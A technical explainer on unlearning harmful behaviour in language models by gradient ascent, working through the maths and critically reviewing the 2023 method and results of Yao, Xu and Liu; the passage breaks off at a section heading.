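# Unlearning harmful behaviour in language models by gradient ascent on harmful text

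## How gradient ascent lowers the probability of a response

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet, so it also learns insults, threats and dangerous instructions. Machine unlearning is a family of methods that alter a trained model so that it stops reproducing some chosen part of what it learned, without retraining it from scratch. Gradient ascent is one of the simplest. A developer collects prompts and responses that the model should not give, called the forget set, and trains the model on them with the sign of the usual update reversed, so that each update makes those responses less likely.

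### Probabilities, loss and perplexity

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which often holds 50,000 tokens or more. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible next tokens are all above zero and sum to one, so a token can lose probability only if others gain it. To write a response, the model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and computes a new distribution. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

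Training needs a single number for how badly the model predicts a given text. For language models this is usually the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and a response y it is

L(y | x) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the response and the prompt serves only as context. With natural logarithms, a token at probability 0.60 adds 0.51 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. A high loss on a response and a low probability of that response are therefore the same fact.

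Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model's perplexity on ordinary text measures how well it still predicts such text. Researchers also measure the fluency of a model's output by computing the output's perplexity under a second, unaltered model.

KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, such as a model's distributions before and after unlearning. For an original distribution p and a new distribution q, it is Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero when the two are equal.

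### Descent, ascent and adapters

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent, the ordinary way to train, moves every parameter a little against its entry. Gradient ascent moves it the other way. With θ for the parameters and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, the two updates are

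descent: θ ← θ − η ∇L  
ascent: θ ← θ + η ∇L

Many unlearning experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of changing all the parameters. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, so that training changes only A and B. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from almost 17 million to 65,536. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

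Gradient ascent can damage a model's other abilities even when it trains only a small adapter. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) combined ascent on 32 text sequences with ordinary training on other text, using standard adapters in a model of 125 million parameters. After 20 passes over the data, the model had not sufficiently forgotten the sequences. More passes or a higher learning rate made it forget them, but it also lost much of its reasoning and dialogue ability.

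### One step on three tokens

The gradient on the logits determines how ascent changes a distribution. For a single target token k, substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives L = −zₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit zᵢ is pᵢ, and the first term contributes −1 for the target alone. So the gradient on each logit is the token's probability, minus one if the token is the target. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) gives the derivation line by line.

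A model with a three-token vocabulary might assign probability 0.60 to the unwanted token and 0.30 and 0.10 to the other two. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is then −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. An ascent step of size 1 adds these amounts to the logits, and after the softmax the probabilities are about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12.

| | Unwanted token | Second token | Third token | Loss on the unwanted token | Next change to its logit |
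|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 | −0.40 |
| After 1 step | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.82 | −0.56 |
| After 2 steps | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 1.46 | −0.77 |
| After 3 steps | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 2.61 | −0.93 |

In the first step, the unwanted token loses 0.16 of probability, and 0.14 of that goes to the second most likely token. Each alternative's logit rises by its own probability, so the most likely alternative gains most. By the third step, the token that began third is also losing probability, although its logit is still rising, because the second token's logit rises much faster. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the same pattern for penalties in reinforcement learning, where the most likely alternative to the penalised token receives the largest increase.

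This matters because the second most likely token is often similar in meaning to the unwanted one. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) analyses the case in which it is a synonym, so the model can still express the idea after losing the word. The analysis is approximate because it lets only the target's logit change and holds the ratios among the other tokens fixed. On that assumption, the second token in the example would take three quarters of the lost probability, but the full calculation gives it about seven eighths, so the approximation, if anything, understates the problem. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes more generally that training through a softmax can only move probability, not remove it, and that some of it will go to text with the same meaning. Measurements on whole responses agree, at least early in training. *LLM Unlearning with LLM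 Beliefs* (2025) found that ascent first moved probability to responses that were already likely, before the distribution collapsed.

As the last column of the table shows, gradient ascent also pushes harder on an unwanted token as the token becomes less likely. The push on the target token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. In ordinary training, this shrinks to zero as p approaches one, so descent slows down as the model learns. In ascent, it grows towards 1 as p approaches zero. The sizes of the pushes on all the logits add up to 2(1 − p), a sum that *GAW-PO* (2026) calculates for the same gradient in preference training. Tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 therefore receive nearly the same push, although a user would hardly ever see either. The loss also has no maximum at which training could settle. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that the model can always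 raise it further, either by lowering the target's logit or by raising all the others.

### Why the method needs a second data set

Gradient ascent on harmful responses specifies what the model should not output, but not what it should output instead. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023), which applied the method to harmful answers in large language models, argues that one cannot know from bad examples alone in which direction the good answers lie. It therefore accepts unrelated or even nonsensical text as a successful response to a harmful prompt. Such text may be tolerable there, but the effect also spreads to other prompts.

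The three-token example changed the logits directly, as if each context had its own. In a real model, the update changes parameters that also produce the logits for every other context. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes this limitation of its own derivation, because a token that receives no direct gradient can still be affected through the shared network. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, measured such effects in ordinary training. It tracked the probabilities of 14 types of response while models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned one preferred answer per prompt. Rewordings of that answer, which were not in the training data, became more likely at first and less likely later, while ungrammatical versions became less likely throughout. The effects of gradient ascent presumably spread in the same way. Developers need some of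 this spread to stop harmful answers to prompts outside the forget set, but it also damages the model's predictions on ordinary text.

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, saw both effects in small recurrent dialogue models. They applied ascent to 500 malicious replies such as "you are stupid", and followed each update with an ordinary update on real dialogue, weighted by 0.1 or 1 depending on the data set. They then measured the share of malicious sentences for which they could find an input that made every word at least as probable as the average word of a real reply. On the Ubuntu data set, this share fell from 16.4% to zero, and on 500 similar sentences kept out of training it fell from 12.6% to 2%. Perplexity on ordinary dialogue rose only slightly, from 59.5 to 60.4. On OpenSubtitles, the share fell from 40.7% to 5.8%, but perplexity rose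 from 70.8 to 77.9.

Gradient ascent on insults can also lower the probability of common words such as "you", "i" and "are", which occur in insults and in nearly all other text. He and Glass found that these words sometimes ended up with a low probability in normal dialogue, especially when the weight on ordinary training was small. They stopped applying ascent to those words, so in the sentence "i hate you", only "hate" received the negative update.

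The more general remedy is the one they were already using. Alongside the forget set, the developer trains on normal data, meaning ordinary prompts and responses, with a second loss that holds the model's behaviour there in place. That second loss is the anchor loss. According to Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of the field, it usually takes one of two forms: ordinary cross-entropy on the normal responses, or the KL divergence between the altered model's next-token distributions and those of the original. In its basic form the quantity to minimise is

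− L(forget set) + λ · anchor loss

where the minus sign turns descent into ascent on the forget set, and the weight λ sets how hard the anchor pulls. Yao and colleagues add a third loss, which supplies random harmless responses to the harmful prompts.

### From deleting data to stopping a behaviour

Machine unlearning was first developed to erase personal data rather than harmful behaviour. Under Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, a person can ask a company to erase their data, but a model trained on that data may still carry traces of it. The natural standard for erasure is a model retrained from scratch without the data to be erased, called the forget set. Ren and colleagues therefore define unlearning as bringing the altered model's output distribution as close as possible to that of the retrained model. Retraining a large language model for every request is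 too expensive, so researchers looked for cheaper approximations. Gradient ascent is an obvious candidate because it runs the original training step backwards.

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied this idea to text that a language model had memorised. They took 200-token passages from a collection known to be easy to extract from GPT-Neo models and raised the loss on them, without an anchor loss, in the versions with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text from outside its training data. The larger models reached that point with little or no drop in performance on nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks. Forgetting many passages at once substantially lowered general ability, but forgetting them one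 small group at a time reduced the harm. The good results therefore come from short runs on a few specific strings, which are a much narrower target than harmfulness.

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) aimed to reduce repetition in generated text. When the language model always chose the most likely token, 43% of the short word sequences it generated were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The researchers added a loss of −log(1 − p) on tokens that had already occurred in the context, alongside the ordinary loss on the correct token. The gradient of this term on the unwanted token's logit is p, the token's probability. In the three-token example, the push would start at 0.60, stronger than that of gradient ascent, and shrink to 0.01 as the token's probability fell to 0.01. The push from gradient ascent does not fade in this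 way. Unlikelihood training still shifts the lost probability to other tokens, and *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises it for raising the probability of irrelevant ones.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) unlearns toxicity without directly lowering the probability of any text. It samples text from the model, groups the samples by toxicity score, and trains the model on each group with a marker for its score in front. A KL penalty keeps the model close to the original. To generate text after training, the user prompts the model with the marker for the least toxic group. For GPT-2 large, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 3.5%, while the perplexity of the output under a larger model rose only from 11.3 to 12.5. Quark requires a toxicity score for every sample and a model that can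 already produce good text to learn from, whereas gradient ascent requires only examples of bad text.

Deleting data and stopping a behaviour require different tests. Retraining a model without one abusive forum would satisfy a request to delete that forum, but the model could still be abusive because the rest of its training data contains plenty of abuse. A model may also stop giving abusive answers while retaining everything it learned from the forum. Ren and colleagues call the first aim removal and the second suppression. They classify gradient ascent as removal because its users intend to remove data, but they report growing evidence that many such methods only suppress behaviour in practice.

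Yao and colleagues treat the prompts and responses in their forget set as examples of harmfulness in general, and do not require them to come from the model's training data. Their main aim is for the model to stop giving harmful answers to similar prompts that it did not see during unlearning. No retrained model exists to compare against, so the test has to be the model's answers to both harmful and ordinary prompts.

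## The 2023 method of Yao, Xu and Liu and its three losses

Yao and colleagues designed their method for a developer who has a collection of harmful answers but no good answers to replace them and no second model to write some. The usual way to make a model behave well is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it towards responses that people wrote or preferred. Paying people to write such responses is expensive. Harmful answers are cheaper to collect, because users report them and testers can provoke more with hostile prompts, a process that developers already largely automate. The method therefore needs only a forget set of harmful answers and some normal data.

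Because the method has no good answers to learn from, Yao, Xu and Liu accept any harmless output, even gibberish. They argue that one harmful answer often does more damage than helpful answers can make up for. They also want answers to normal prompts to stay as close as possible to the original model's, and the method to use far less compute than retraining.

The premise is stricter than most developers would need. A refusal can be a single fixed sentence, which takes almost no effort to write, and the version of the paper published at NeurIPS in 2024 includes an experiment that trains the model to answer "I can't assist it." Training on a fixed refusal also specifies the new output exactly, whereas *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) notes that models trained with ascent tend to produce random tokens.

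### Why the authors chose ascent

Their first reason is that ascent is more direct. When a user asks how to hurt people, a model without safety training gives high probability to first words such as "Gun", "Poison" and "Fire". RLHF would need many updates to make these words less likely than the helpful alternatives, whereas ascent lowers their probability at once. Yao and colleagues say this is "almost guaranteed" to prevent harmful answers, but their example suggests it is not. Lowering the probability of one token mostly raises that of the next most likely one, so lowering "Gun" would raise "Poison". The forget set therefore has to cover many such alternatives, or training has to continue until it has lowered each in turn.

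The second reason is that gradient ascent takes relatively little compute, because a step requires about as much as a step of ordinary fine-tuning and the forget set is usually small. Some earlier unlearning methods instead use the second derivatives of the loss to estimate the effect of removing an example from the training data. These derivatives form a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, which would have more than 10¹⁸ entries for a model of 1.3 billion parameters.

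Researchers who worked on classifiers distrusted gradient ascent as too crude, because moving away from an unwanted behaviour can have unexpected effects elsewhere. Yao and colleagues reply that large language models have enough capacity to tolerate operations that would disrupt a small classifier. They offer no experiment to support this, and they themselves report that answers to normal prompts deteriorate easily. The results of Jang and colleagues support only the weaker claim that larger models tolerate ascent better in short runs on a few memorised passages.

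### The update

Each training step combines three losses:

θ ← θ − ε₁ ∇L_fgt − ε₂ ∇L_rdn − ε₃ ∇L_nor

The loss weights ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ set how strongly each loss pulls on the parameters. With x for a prompt, y for a response and L(y | x) for the cross-entropy loss defined earlier, the three losses are

L_fgt = − Σ L(y_fgt | x_fgt)

L_rdn = Σ (1/N) Σ L(y_rdn | x_fgt)

L_nor = Σ Σᵢ KL(p_original ‖ p_current) at token i of y_nor

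The forget loss L_fgt is the gradient ascent on the harmful response y_fgt.

The random mismatch loss L_rdn has no minus sign, so it trains the model to answer the same harmful prompt with each of N random, harmless responses y_rdn, which the developer can take from the normal data. A model can stop giving a harmful answer by losing either the harmful content or the ability to write coherently. Yao and colleagues argue that training on grammatical sentences, even irrelevant ones, makes the second outcome less likely. They also argue that this loss helps when ascent alone is too weak, a claim examined below. Setting ε₂ to zero removes the loss and leaves what they call plain gradient ascent.

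L_nor is the anchor loss, here in its KL form.

The forget and mismatch losses cover only the response. Yao, Xu and Liu found this much more effective than including the prompt, though they give neither figures nor an explanation. The reason is probably that users write the prompts. Making a harmful question less probable does nothing to prevent a harmful answer to it, and part of each update goes into lowering the probability of the ordinary words in the question.

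### The direction of the KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. Yao and colleagues use the forward direction, with the original model first. Each token contributes p log(p/q), where p is its original probability and q its current one. This grows without limit if q approaches zero while p does not, so the loss heavily penalises the current model for giving almost no probability to a token that was plausible under the original. In the reverse direction, which RLHF normally uses, each token contributes q log(q/p), so a token whose probability has fallen close to zero adds almost nothing.

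Suppose the original model gave two words a probability of 0.5 each, and the current model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The forward divergence is 1.61 and the reverse is 0.64. If the second word's probability falls further towards zero, the forward divergence keeps growing, but the reverse never exceeds 0.69. Gradient ascent does its damage by driving probabilities towards zero, so the forward divergence protects against it better.

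### One training step

Suppose the forget set contains the prompt "My brother is learning the violin. What should I tell him?" with the response "Tell him he is hopeless." For the mismatch loss, the developer draws the unrelated sentence "Penguins live in the southern hemisphere." The normal data include the question "What do bees make?" and the answer "Bees make honey."

The model first computes a probability for each possible first word of the answer to the violin question. Suppose it gives "Tell" a probability of 0.40, "Say" 0.25 and "Penguins" 0.0001, with the rest spread over thousands of other words. If the loss weights are equal and the step acts directly on the logits with size 1, the changes are as follows.

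| | "Tell" | "Say" | "Penguins" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Change in logit from ascent | −0.60 | +0.25 | about 0 |
| Change in logit from mismatch | −0.40 | −0.25 | +1.00 |
| Total change in logit | −1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Probability after ascent alone | 0.25 | 0.36 | about 0.0001 |
| Probability after both | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.0004 |

The mismatch loss cancels the increase that ascent gives to the logit of "Say". The probability of "Say" still rises, because "Tell" has lost some probability and "Penguins" has gained very little, but it rises less than under ascent alone. "Penguins" will become a likely first word only after many more steps.

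From the second word on, the two losses act in different contexts. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of "him" after "Tell" and of "hopeless" after "Tell him he is", while the mismatch loss raises the probability of "live" after "Penguins". The losses then affect each other only because the model uses the same parameters in all these contexts.

The anchor has no effect on the first step. The current model is still identical to the original, so the divergence on the answer about bees is zero, and so is its gradient. The anchor starts to act at the second step, once the other losses have changed the model's predictions about bees. It therefore corrects damage only after it has occurred, and only damage that shows up on the normal data.

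The code that Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) released with their preprint, *LLM Unlearning*, uses batches of two harmful answers and two normal ones by default, and draws five random responses for each batch. The random responses include both correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. A frozen copy of the original model has to stay in memory to supply the anchor's reference distributions.

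The code also departs from the equations in ways that affect anyone who reuses the loss weights. It averages the forget and mismatch losses over the tokens of each response, whereas the equations sum them, which would give long responses more influence than short ones. It computes the anchor over the whole normal text, including the question. The mismatch loss also appears to cover the harmful question by mistake, because the code finds the start of a random answer by counting the fields in the tokenizer's output instead of the tokens. This trains the model to predict harmful questions, although the loss should cover only the response.

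### A high loss did not mean harmless answers

Yao and colleagues drew three lessons from experiments on OPT-1.3B, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They took harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with safety labels, and normal data from TruthfulQA.

In the first experiment, the loss on the forget set rose above 60 after about 200 batches of gradient ascent, but the model still gave harmful answers to harmful prompts. For example, it produced an insult when asked for insults about someone's hair. It returned only blank space after about 1,000 batches. If the loss of 60 is the per-token average that the released code records, the typical token of a harmful answer in the forget set had a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, so the model had practically no chance of repeating those answers.

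The loss measures only the probability of the recorded answers, but a harmful prompt has very many other harmful answers. In the violin example, the model could give "Tell him he is hopeless" a negligible probability and reply "Say he should give up" instead. A classifier with ten labels does not have this problem, because once it gives the old label a low probability, it has to output another.

The way the loss is computed adds to the gap. During training, the model predicts each token of the recorded answer from the earlier tokens of that answer, but when it generates text, it continues from its own words. If it opens with "Say" instead of "Tell", it makes every later prediction in a context that the forget set may not cover. The average loss can also rise because a few tokens become extremely improbable while the others hardly change.

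To remedy this, Yao, Xu and Liu continued training for three to five times as many batches after the loss had become abnormally high. This gives a rough training length but no criterion for stopping at a particular point, so a developer still has to generate answers and judge them. The released code includes a limit of 100 on the loss, but it compares that limit with the negative of the loss, which is always below 100, so only the step limit can end a run.

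### Cross-entropy held normal behaviour less well than KL

With the longer training, the model produced nonsense on normal prompts as well as harmful ones after about 1,000 batches of ascent. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated the formatting label "Answer:" over and over. The blank output on harmful prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model had lost harmful behaviour in particular, since it may have been losing the ability to answer questions.

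Yao and colleagues illustrated this damage less convincingly in their preprint than in the published paper. In the preprint, the model gave fluent but false answers to two of the three normal prompts, for example stating that China's population was over two billion. The published version replaced these two with prompts that produced only symbols or spaces. Neither version reports how often such failures occurred.

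Yao, Xu and Liu first tried to prevent the damage with ordinary cross-entropy on the normal data, but found that it did not preserve normal behaviour well. Minimising the KL divergence from the original model worked best. They give no figures for this comparison, but a difference in the gradients may explain the result. The cross-entropy gradient on each logit is the token's current probability minus one or zero, whereas the forward KL gradient is the current probability minus the original probability.

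Suppose the original model gives "honey" a probability of 0.7 and "wax" 0.2 after "Bees make", and the normal data contain "honey". Cross-entropy pushes "honey" towards 1 and "wax" towards 0, even if unlearning has changed neither. KL changes neither while they keep their original probabilities, and raises "wax" again if it falls. It also uses the original probability of every token in the vocabulary, so one sentence of normal data provides far more information about what to preserve.

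A KL anchor also preserves the original model's mistakes, which fits the authors' aim of leaving normal behaviour unchanged. The anchor therefore does not train the model to give TruthfulQA's correct answers, and uses them only as text on which to compare the two models.

### Normal data in a different format created a shortcut

If the forget set consists of questions and answers while the normal data are passages from novels, the model can satisfy all the losses by responding badly to anything that looks like a question. Yao and colleagues therefore matched the two formats. They paired PKU-SafeRLHF with TruthfulQA because both contain questions and answers, and used other book text as the normal data when unlearning a Harry Potter novel.

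They report this lesson without measurements too, but later work on unlearning facts treats surface form as a serious problem. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies how unlearned answers return when the model trains on harmless data, and its title calls syntax the hidden driver of unlearning failures. In its main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model unlearns facts about ten fictitious authors by gradient ascent, among other methods. To separate the effects of form and subject, it compares further training on questions that ask for other authors' names with further training on different questions about the same authors.

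*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) rephrases its normal training questions to match the style of the forget set. It also tests for the shortcut directly, using questions that have the form of the forgotten ones but an unrelated subject. For example, a model that should forget the Challenger disaster is asked how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Together with questions at varying distances from the forgotten topic, these showed that models had forgotten far too much. The same models had seemed to retain their knowledge well when tested on the normal questions from their training.

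Even when the formats match, harmful questions from PKU-SafeRLHF and factual questions from TruthfulQA differ in subject and tone, and a model could learn to react to those differences instead. Yao and colleagues rely on such a difference when they apply their method to false answers. The questions to unlearn are deliberately misleading and the normal ones are straightforward, so the model only has to learn which kind not to answer. For harmful behaviour, the difficult cases are harmless questions about dangerous subjects, and general factual questions give the model little practice with them. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) found that using any single set of related normal data gave worse results than using a varied mixture, which suggests that TruthfulQA alone is a narrow choice of normal data.

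### Whether random mismatch strengthens ascent

The second argument for the mismatch loss is mathematical. Let g_y be the gradient of the loss on the harmful response, g_r the gradient of the loss on the random response, and η the size of a small step. For a small change Δθ in the parameters, the loss on the harmful response changes by approximately g_y · Δθ. Ascent alone sets Δθ = η g_y, so

change in loss ≈ η ‖g_y‖²

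This is never negative, but it is tiny when g_y is small. Adding the mismatch loss with equal weight gives Δθ = η (g_y − g_r), so

change in loss ≈ η ‖g_y‖² − η g_y · g_r

The added term increases the loss on the harmful response only if g_y · g_r is negative, meaning the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions. If they point in similar directions, the mismatch loss counteracts the ascent. Yao and colleagues write that they "hope" a randomly chosen answer will, with some probability, have an opposing gradient. They do not measure how often this happens, although that would require only the two gradients and their dot product.

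The condition can be checked exactly for a single token if the update acts directly on the logits. At the first word of the answer, the harmful and random responses share a context, and the product g_y · g_r equals Σᵢ pᵢ² − p_y − p_r, where p_y and p_r are the probabilities of the harmful and random words. The table applies this formula to a vocabulary of three words at two invented stages of training.

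| | Harmful word | Random word | Third word | Change in loss from ascent | Change added by mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.009 | +0.0002 | +0.0108 |
| Later in training | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | +1.94 | −0.94 |

At the first stage, the model is almost certain of the harmful word, so ascent hardly changes that word's probability. The mismatch loss adds about 60 times as much change, which supports the argument in just the case the authors had in mind. At the later stage, a third word has become the most likely. Training towards the random word lowers the third word's probability, which returns some probability to the harmful word and cancels almost half the effect of ascent. This may still be desirable, because if the third word begins another harmful answer, the developer wants it to become less likely, even though the loss on the recorded answer then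 rises more slowly. The derivation uses that loss to measure success, although the authors' first lesson had shown it to be unreliable for that purpose.

Over a whole response, the sign of the product is harder to predict. Two English sentences use many of the same parameters for spelling and grammar, so their gradients tend to agree. Yao, Xu and Liu's other argument for the mismatch loss depends on this agreement, because training on a grammatical sentence protects the model's grammar only by undoing part of what ascent does to it. Both arguments could hold if the gradients agree on grammar and oppose each other on content. One would have to measure which effect is larger, and at what stage of training.

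### What changed between the preprint and the published version

The preprint gave a different second reason for the mismatch loss, that it helped preserve the quality of answers to normal prompts. The NeurIPS version drops this claim and says instead that the loss stabilises unlearning when the gradient is small, referring to the derivation above. Yao and colleagues kept the older claim in their conference slides for the published version.

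The sample answers also differ between the two versions. In the preprint, many responses to harmful prompts appear as blank space. For the NeurIPS version, Yao, Xu and Liu ran the outputs of both forms of the method through a separate gibberish detector and replaced whatever it flagged with "I can't assist it." Most of the harmful prompts in the samples now seem to receive a refusal, but the filter inserted it in place of nonsense from the model. A few outputs were coherent enough to pass the filter. For example, when asked whom to steal money from, OPT-1.3B with the mismatch loss replied that nothing in the universe is as massive as the solar system.

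The NeurIPS version adds one limitation, that the method may cause refusals on normal prompts. For example, in one of its samples, the same model answered "I can't assist it" when asked who lives at 4 Privet Drive, Harry Potter's address.

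## What the 2023 experiments found on harm, fluency and usefulness

Yao and colleagues tested their method on OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B. All three were base models, which continue text and have had no safety training. Before unlearning, each model gave a harmful answer to the harmful test prompts about half the time.

The forget set again came from the training part of PKU-SafeRLHF, and the normal data came from TruthfulQA. The researchers ran unlearning on each model twice, once with plain ascent and once with the mismatch loss added, both times with the anchor. As a baseline, they fine-tuned each original model on BookCorpus, a collection of books, to test whether further training on ordinary text is enough to displace the harmful behaviour.

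They then collected responses to 200 harmful prompts from the forget set, 200 unseen ones from the test part of PKU-SafeRLHF, and 200 normal questions from TruthfulQA. For the harmful prompts they report three measures. The harmful rate is the share of responses that a moderation model flags. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the text. They define fluency as the perplexity of the text under the original model, but some of their values are below 1, which is impossible for a perplexity. The numbers are probably average losses per token, in which case 2.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 15. They recorded fluency as not meaningful where more than 80% of the generated text was one repeated character.

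The researchers report two scores for the normal questions, and higher is better for both. The first comes from a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like an answer. The second measures similarity to the original model's responses. The researchers drew three responses from each model, compared every pair with BLEURT, a learned measure of how close two sentences are in meaning, and kept the highest score. Two responses sampled from the same model also differ, so the original model's row gives the similarity to expect if nothing has changed.

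| | Harmful, trained prompts | Harmful, unseen prompts | Diversity, trained prompts | Fluency, trained prompts | Reward, normal | Similarity, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, original | 47% | 53% | 0.787 | 2.66 | −3.60 | −0.78 |
| BookCorpus | 34.5% | 34.5% | 0.582 | 2.69 | −5.26 | −1.14 |
| Ascent | 1% | 3% | 0.118 | none | −3.84 | −1.03 |
| Ascent + mismatch | 6% | 7% | 0.832 | 1.51 | −2.98 | −0.94 |
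| OPT-2.7B, original | 52.5% | 52.5% | 0.823 | 2.72 | −3.61 | −0.83 |
| BookCorpus | 15% | 16% | 0.572 | 3.80 | −5.41 | −1.47 |
| Ascent | 1.5% | 4% | 0.206 | none | −3.28 | −1.00 |
| Ascent + mismatch | 3% | 4% | 0.275 | none | −2.96 | −1.16 |
| Llama 2 7B, original | 54% | 51.5% | 0.355 | 0.80 | −3.34 | −0.42 |
| BookCorpus | 51% | 52.5% | 0.394 | 0.80 | −2.94 | −0.44 |
| Ascent | 2% | 1% | 0.953 | 1.29 | −4.25 | −0.69 |
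| Ascent + mismatch | 1% | 3% | 0.240 | none | −3.44 | −1.32 |

### Harmful answers became rare in all three models

On OPT-1.3B, plain ascent cut the rate of harmful answers to unseen prompts from 53% to 3%, and ascent with mismatch cut it to 7%. None of the six unlearned models exceeded 7% on either the unseen prompts or the trained ones. The rates on the two sets were close, so the effect spread beyond the recorded answers, which was one of the paper's goals.

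The test is not enough to support Yao and colleagues' conclusion that the models had forgotten the concept of harmful behaviour. The unseen prompts came from the same data set as the trained ones, so a model that had only learned to recognise prompts of that kind and answer them with blank space would have scored just as well.

With 200 prompts, a rate of 3% means six harmful responses. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 6% for a rate of 3%, and about 4% to 11% for a rate of 7%. The fall from one half is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the differences between the forms of unlearning. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, because the test prompts seem to include duplicates. The paper prints OPT-1.3B's responses to seven unseen prompts, and one of those prompts appears twice.

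A model's harmful rate can fall even when its training does not target harmful answers. In the BookCorpus baseline, training OPT-2.7B on books cut its harmful rate on unseen prompts from 52.5% to 16%. Its sample responses read like scraps of dialogue from different novels. Such text rarely addresses the question, so it can hardly give harmful help. Because nonsense counts as a success on harmful prompts, the harmful rate cannot distinguish a model that has lost its harmful behaviour from one that can no longer answer questions of that type.

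Some of the "harmful" prompts are harmless. PKU-SafeRLHF labels the responses as safe or unsafe, and its questions include how to reduce the risk of being struck by lightning. The preprint by Yao and colleagues shows sample responses to this question without the later gibberish filter. The original Llama 2 gave sensible advice, such as not standing under a tall tree. After plain ascent it repeated a short string of letters, and after ascent with mismatch it returned blank space. OPT-1.3B also returned blank space after plain ascent when asked how to be sure of passing a college final. These repetitive and blank responses lower the harmful rate. The scores for normal behaviour do not measure the loss of useful answers to such prompts, because the normal questions all come from TruthfulQA.

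The moderation model that judged the responses was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper presents this as an advantage, because a classifier should be accurate on the kind of data it was trained on. This argument is reasonable for the original models' answers but weaker for the unlearned models, whose blank or repetitive output looks nothing like the answers in the data set. The forget set also comes from PKU-SafeRLHF, so if the labels miss some kind of harm, the forget set will not contain it and the classifier will not flag it. A second classifier, or human ratings of a sample, would have been an easy check, but the paper reports neither.

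### Random mismatch kept the text varied in only one model

Plain gradient ascent reduced the diversity of OPT-1.3B's output on trained harmful prompts from 0.787 to 0.118. With the mismatch loss added, diversity was 0.832 and the fluency score was better than the original model's. On these figures alone, the mismatch loss seems to prevent gibberish but allow a few more harmful answers.

The benefit did not extend to the other two models. With the mismatch loss, diversity was 0.275 on OPT-2.7B and 0.240 on Llama 2, and both models' text was too repetitive to score for fluency. The OPT-2.7B figure is hardly better than the 0.206 from plain ascent. Even on OPT-1.3B, the mismatch loss may not have caused the improvement, because the runs with and without it used different settings.

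The sample responses cast further doubt on the OPT-1.3B result. Yao and colleagues print 14 responses to harmful prompts from that model after ascent with mismatch. Ten are blank, two are single words, and only two are sentences. For OPT-2.7B with mismatch, 11 of the 14 are blank. The two sets of samples are almost equally empty, yet the diversity score is about 0.8 for OPT-1.3B and 0.2 to 0.3 for OPT-2.7B. If blank responses count as zero, the OPT-1.3B samples could average at most 0.29, because only four contain any text. The 14 samples may be unusual or come from a different run, or the calculation may have treated blanks differently for the two models. Neither version of the paper explains how blank responses enter the average.

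Llama 2 after plain ascent has the highest diversity in the table, 0.953, but the samples show that this is also an artefact. On most harmful prompts, the model repeated the same few letters without a space until it reached the length limit. If the diversity calculation splits text at spaces, it treats each such response as a single word, which is always 100% distinct. The test for meaningless output looks for one repeated character, so it misses these strings, and the fluency score of 1.29 is therefore based on gibberish.

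Repetitive text can also get a good fluency score, because after a few repetitions the original model can predict the next one with near certainty. The original Llama 2 and its BookCorpus version had the best scores in the table, 0.80, but both often repeated themselves or went on to invent new questions, and their diversity was below 0.4. The improvement from 2.66 to 1.51 on OPT-1.3B could therefore mean that its text became more natural or only more predictable.

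### Ordinary questions were a narrow test of usefulness

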